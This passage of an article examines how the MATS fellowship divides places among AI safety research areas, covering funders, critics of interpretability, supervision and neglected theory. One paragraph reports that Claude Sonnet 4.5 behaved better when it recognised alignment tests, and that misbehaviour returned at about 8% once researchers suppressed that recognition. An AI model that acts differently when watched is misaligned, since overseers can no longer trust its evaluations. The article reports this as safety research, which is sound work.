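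Both accounts can be true. A funder that never comments on individual mentors can still influence which ones are selected if the programme designed its selection process around that funder's judgement and consults many of the same experts. The panel for winter 2024–25 also included people from grantmaking organisations. It is less clear when the committee began. Kidd said MATS had built it early on, but in winter 2023–24 the MATS executive was still reviewing mentors itself, and an advisory board was only planned for future cohorts.

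Kidd said other funders, Longview Philanthropy and perhaps the Navigation Fund, were more selective about the research they wanted MATS to support, because they look for gaps that Coefficient Giving has left. Their influence would tend to spread fellows across more research areas. Without figures for how much each funder gave and on what conditions, it is hard to say which effect was larger.

Funders had a second, more direct influence over which projects continued. After the winter 2023–24 programme, 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, for money to continue their work in the extension, and the fund supported 30 of them. MATS treated outside funding as independent evidence of quality when deciding whom to admit to the extension, so a fellow could lose both the money and the place if a grantmaker doubted the topic. The figures aren't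 broken down by research area, so they don't show whether interpretability and evaluations projects did better than the rest.

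## Whether programmes should steer fellows toward neglected research

MATS now turns away most of the researchers who apply to be mentors, so its choices decide how many places each area gets. It could take the mentors its advisers rate highest. Steering would mean also giving an area extra places because too few people work on it. Some of those who want MATS to steer would cut areas that others want to expand.

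### Projects with quick feedback

The dispute goes back at least to 2023, when a reader of MATS's summer report worried that the programme was focusing too much on projects with clear feedback. When asked what the shares of evaluations and mechanistic interpretability should be, the reader guessed half their existing shares or less, especially for evaluations. Half would be about 17% for evaluations and 10% for mechanistic interpretability. The reader was unsure and didn't estimate what fellows in the freed places would achieve.

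Kidd defended projects that "touch reality" partly because MATS was mainly a programme for "prosaic" alignment, which assumes that dangerous AI systems will be much like today's. He also listed speculative or neglected agendas that MATS had supported as exploration in that cohort, including agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and activation engineering, which was then a new way of changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal state.

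Activation engineering later proved useful. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour fell to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers then suppressed the part of its internal state associated with being tested, and misbehaviour returned at about 8%. A programme that had backed only established agendas in 2023 would have missed an early chance to develop this kind of technique. But activation engineering gives quick feedback, because a researcher can edit the model and immediately see what changes, so its success is a good argument for exploration but a weaker one for slow theoretical work.

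### Governance and the division of labour

Akash thought that MATS shaped its fellows' interests through its selection, and wanted it to have many more governance and technical governance mentors and a mix closer to ERA's two-thirds. Akash reasoned that AI companies are popular and can pay for technical talent, while governments find hiring much harder. Akash acknowledged that working in AI policy might be a source of bias.

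Kidd pointed to other fellowships that already served governance, and said MATS would try to support many of ERA's mentors if ERA disappeared. He added that some MATS research, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities, helps policymakers indirectly. Moving a fellow from evaluations to governance might therefore help policy less than the labels suggest.

Kidd treated the fellowships as a single system in which each programme does what the others don't. MATS applied a similar test to individual mentors, reasoning that it might add little for those who could already recruit easily through universities or normal hiring. If that reasoning counts against governance, it should also count against interpretability, which had teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as several academic groups. Other governance programmes give MATS a good reason to concentrate on technical research,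 but not to favour any particular mix of technical areas.

### Looking under the streetlight

Some critics think most technical research is aimed at the wrong problems. They often cite the streetlight effect, named after a joke about someone who searches for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. In a discussion of Kidd's 2024 report on employers' needs, one commenter wrote that newcomers should know that research within the current paradigm is "inevitably streetlighting", even if it is more tractable and better funded. The commenter argued that interpretability researchers look inside language models for things people already mostly understand, and that they will get stuck when an AI system starts inventing concepts that no human has.

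One participant partly agreed, but thought interpretability researchers could choose questions closer to the hard part, such as how a model's concepts correspond to ours. Another argued that researchers can find ways to test questions that nobody can test yet, and that useful research often begins with a simple experiment and a surprising result. The critic thought this was worth trying, but saw little sign that researchers were moving towards the harder questions and no guarantee that experiments could address them.

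The critic wanted to fund promising newcomers to tackle the core problems independently, even if that meant taking money from existing research. Moving a few MATS places to theory wouldn't achieve that, because those fellows would mostly work on an established theorist's agenda. A programme would have to select people for their own ideas and probably give them more time.

One writer suggested that interpretability dominates alignment research because AI companies can use it to build better products. A researcher replied with a simpler explanation, that interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while most directions that could help align very advanced AI are "utterly soul grinding". The researcher thus concedes much of the streetlight objection. If people avoid important problems because the work is miserable, a programme that follows their preferences will neglect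 those problems too. But fellows assigned to such work reluctantly might achieve very little, so longer funding and good colleagues may help more.

### Supervision and fit

Steering can also fail because a neglected area lacks good supervisors. Suppose a successful project there is worth twice as much as one in interpretability. If a fellow has a 40% chance of success with a strong interpretability mentor but only a 20% chance with a weak mentor in the neglected area, the expected value is the same either way (0.4 × 1 = 0.2 × 2), and moving the fellow gains nothing. Anyone proposing the move has to estimate how much weaker supervision would lower the chance of success, as well as how much more a success would be worth.

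MATS's surveys suggest the loss could be considerable. After the winter 2023–24 programme, 38% of fellows called mentorship its most valuable part. Mentors' time was also scarce, and 95% of mentors said taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects. Places reserved for a neglected area may also go unfilled. In summer 2023, one mentor took no fellows because no applicant met the required standard.

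In their report on the winter cohort, Rocket and colleagues gave mentors' judgement as the main reason for letting mentors choose their own fellows. Mentors probably know best who can contribute to their projects, and they can often tell what a beginner could finish in a few months. But this doesn't make them the best judges of how many places their field deserves, since two mentors can both pick excellent fellows and still disagree about the value of each other's research.

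MATS worries about changing the field's make-up by accident, which could happen even if it never tries to steer. As a simplified example, suppose that 150 of the field's 500 technical researchers, or 30%, work on interpretability. Five cohorts of 60 then join, with 44% of each in interpretability, as in winter 2023–24. If everyone stays and nobody else enters, interpretability grows to about 282 of 800 researchers, or 35%, even though nobody decided that the field needed more of it.

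A passive programme can therefore change the field just by following the preferences of its applicants and mentors. Heavy steering is also risky, because staff who sent 44% of fellows into unproductive research would change the field just as much. The programme's size is a reason to choose its mix of projects deliberately, but also to make changes small enough to reverse.

### How MATS steers

MATS most clearly chose to steer fellows in 2024, when it planned to take fewer mechanistic interpretability mentors and shift places towards evaluations, scalable oversight and control. Rocket and colleagues said this was because mechanistic interpretability was over-represented, but they didn't publish an estimate of what one more fellow would achieve in each area. Kidd later said the planned split between areas reflected which mentors were available as well as research priorities.

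The cut was also milder than it sounds, because MATS was growing and the number of interpretability mentors rose even as their share fell. When a reader asked why the summer 2024 list still had so many interpretability mentors, one of the mentors counted 11 of 39 (28%) working on mechanistic interpretability, compared with about 8 of 23 (35%) the previous winter. These counts don't include how many fellows each mentor took.

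MATS also steered fellows by keeping some places for variety in winter 2024–25. For certain neglected areas, it paid special attention to the ratings of specialist advisers, who can spot good work that others might miss but are also more likely to believe in their own field. It also considered variety when it filled unused places from its waiting list. Even the mentors chosen for variety generally needed a rating of at least 5 out of 10, so a neglected topic could help a middling application but was unlikely to save a poor one.

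MATS could use its new autumn 2026 tracks, Biosecurity and Founding & Field-Building, to influence who applied as well as whom it accepted. It encouraged applications from policy professionals, especially those with backgrounds in areas such as biosecurity, national security and nuclear policy, some of whom might have overlooked a programme known for technical alignment. MATS launched the tracks along with an extra yearly cohort, so they didn't necessarily take places from existing areas. However, neither track does much to address the streetlight objection, because founding organisations isn't a research agenda and some biosecurity projects may be evaluations.

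On The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd compared MATS to an index fund because it backs many approaches, including a few moonshots. He argued that even research expected to take decades is worth pursuing now, since AI systems might eventually do much of the work in far less time. The index fund comparison is only partly accurate. A typical index fund follows other investors' judgements by holding companies in proportion to their market value, while MATS departs from the prevailing view whenever it chooses a mentor for variety.

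### A programme for neglected basic research

Another option is to leave neglected research to a programme designed for it. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Kidd explained why he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, the interdisciplinary programme. He thought MATS had the better overall mix, but PIBBSS was valuable given what MATS and the AI companies already covered. He also thought PIBBSS's more speculative research might become critical if mainstream approaches failed or if advanced AI arrived later than he expected.

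Kidd also thought MATS was a poor place to train people who connect theory with experiments and sometimes start new agendas. He wrote that they need 12 to 24 months, and MATS then offered ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. MATS also selected fellows to suit established mentors rather than for their own ideas. Time is less of an obstacle now that extensions last six to twelve months, but the main programme is still only 10 to 12 weeks long and mentors still choose the fellows.

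Kidd cited Adam Shai's approach to interpretability as one of PIBBSS's successes. It draws on computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of how systems store and process information. A neglected idea can therefore belong to a popular field. Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might be moving towards more mainstream interpretability, which he thought would be a mistake. He also noted that large funders had been moving away from both agent foundations and interpretability. If that continued, parts of interpretability could become neglected too.

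Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with its research output in the first two years. She had seen promising theories come to nothing because their authors never had to test them. She supported having 10–15% of the cohort do empirical machine-learning work, but would worry about the programme's character if that share rose above 20%. Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted that scientists such as Carnot or Shannon had relied on immediate feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, the research director of PIBBSS, thought both scientists had probably benefited from the practical advances of their day.

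Ammann strongly favours theory, and her experience still gives some support to Kidd's 2023 defence of projects with quick feedback. But she wanted theorists to find ways to test their ideas, which is different from giving their places to people already doing evaluations or interpretability.

### Nanda's advice and its critics

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks the field attracts too many people relative to other safety research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, he said that anyone trying to allocate people efficiently should expect the field to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". He described it as fascinating and easy to start without much computing power, and said it has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control. He advised people without a strong preference to choose a more neglected area.

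Nanda still wanted more talented people in every area of AI safety, including his own. He thought others overestimated how easily researchers could switch fields, and said he would be much less effective elsewhere. He advised trying several areas and applying widely. His view that interpretability is oversubscribed is more credible because he has an interest in attracting people to it. But even if many applicants follow his advice, the number of interpretability fellows won't fall as long as the streams offer the same number of places and can still fill them.

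In late 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had abandoned the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks for what it called a pragmatic approach. The team urged interpretability researchers to choose important, neglected safety problems that suited their skills, and to use the simplest method that works, even if that is just reading a model's written reasoning. It also recommended measurable tests of progress, and usually aimed to find out within two weeks whether an idea was promising.

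The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's internal activity into separate, understandable features. It found them useful for discovering unexpected things, but not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, said this outcome had been entirely foreseeable. If he is right, that is an argument for having steered people away earlier, although the team could point to practical successes.

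The pragmatic approach lets fellows move to neglected problems without leaving interpretability. A fellow who switches from sparse autoencoders to studying how models reason may keep the same mentor and track, so project counts by area would not show the change. Nanda's MATS stream already allows such projects.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected to choosing research by its expected impact, comparative advantage or likely payoff within ten years. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that such planning steers people away from important discoveries. His objection also applies to programmes that pick neglected areas by estimating their value. Ngo said that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He was unsure whether evaluations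 and almost all governance work did good or harm, a view nearly opposite to Akash's.

Rohin Shah, also at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from practical, engineering-style work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Nanda's team wanted some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but thought too many were already doing so because they enjoyed it. Ngo and Shah disagree about whether practical improvements can reliably make advanced AI safer without a deeper science of intelligence. If they can, there is a good case for moving fellows towards control and oversight, but otherwise the move would take people away from the research that matters most.
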